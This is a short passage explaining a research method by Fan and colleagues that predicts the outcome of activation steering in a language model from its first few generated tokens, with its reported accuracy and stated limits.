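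Their predictor compares the model's activations with and without steering on the first few tokens the steered model generates. With at most six tokens, it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on concepts it had not seen. Macro-F1 measures prediction accuracy averaged over the three labels, where 1 is perfect. Like the trial dose, this method requires running the intervention briefly. Fan and colleagues did not test edits to individual facts, and their labels do not cover damage to other knowledge.
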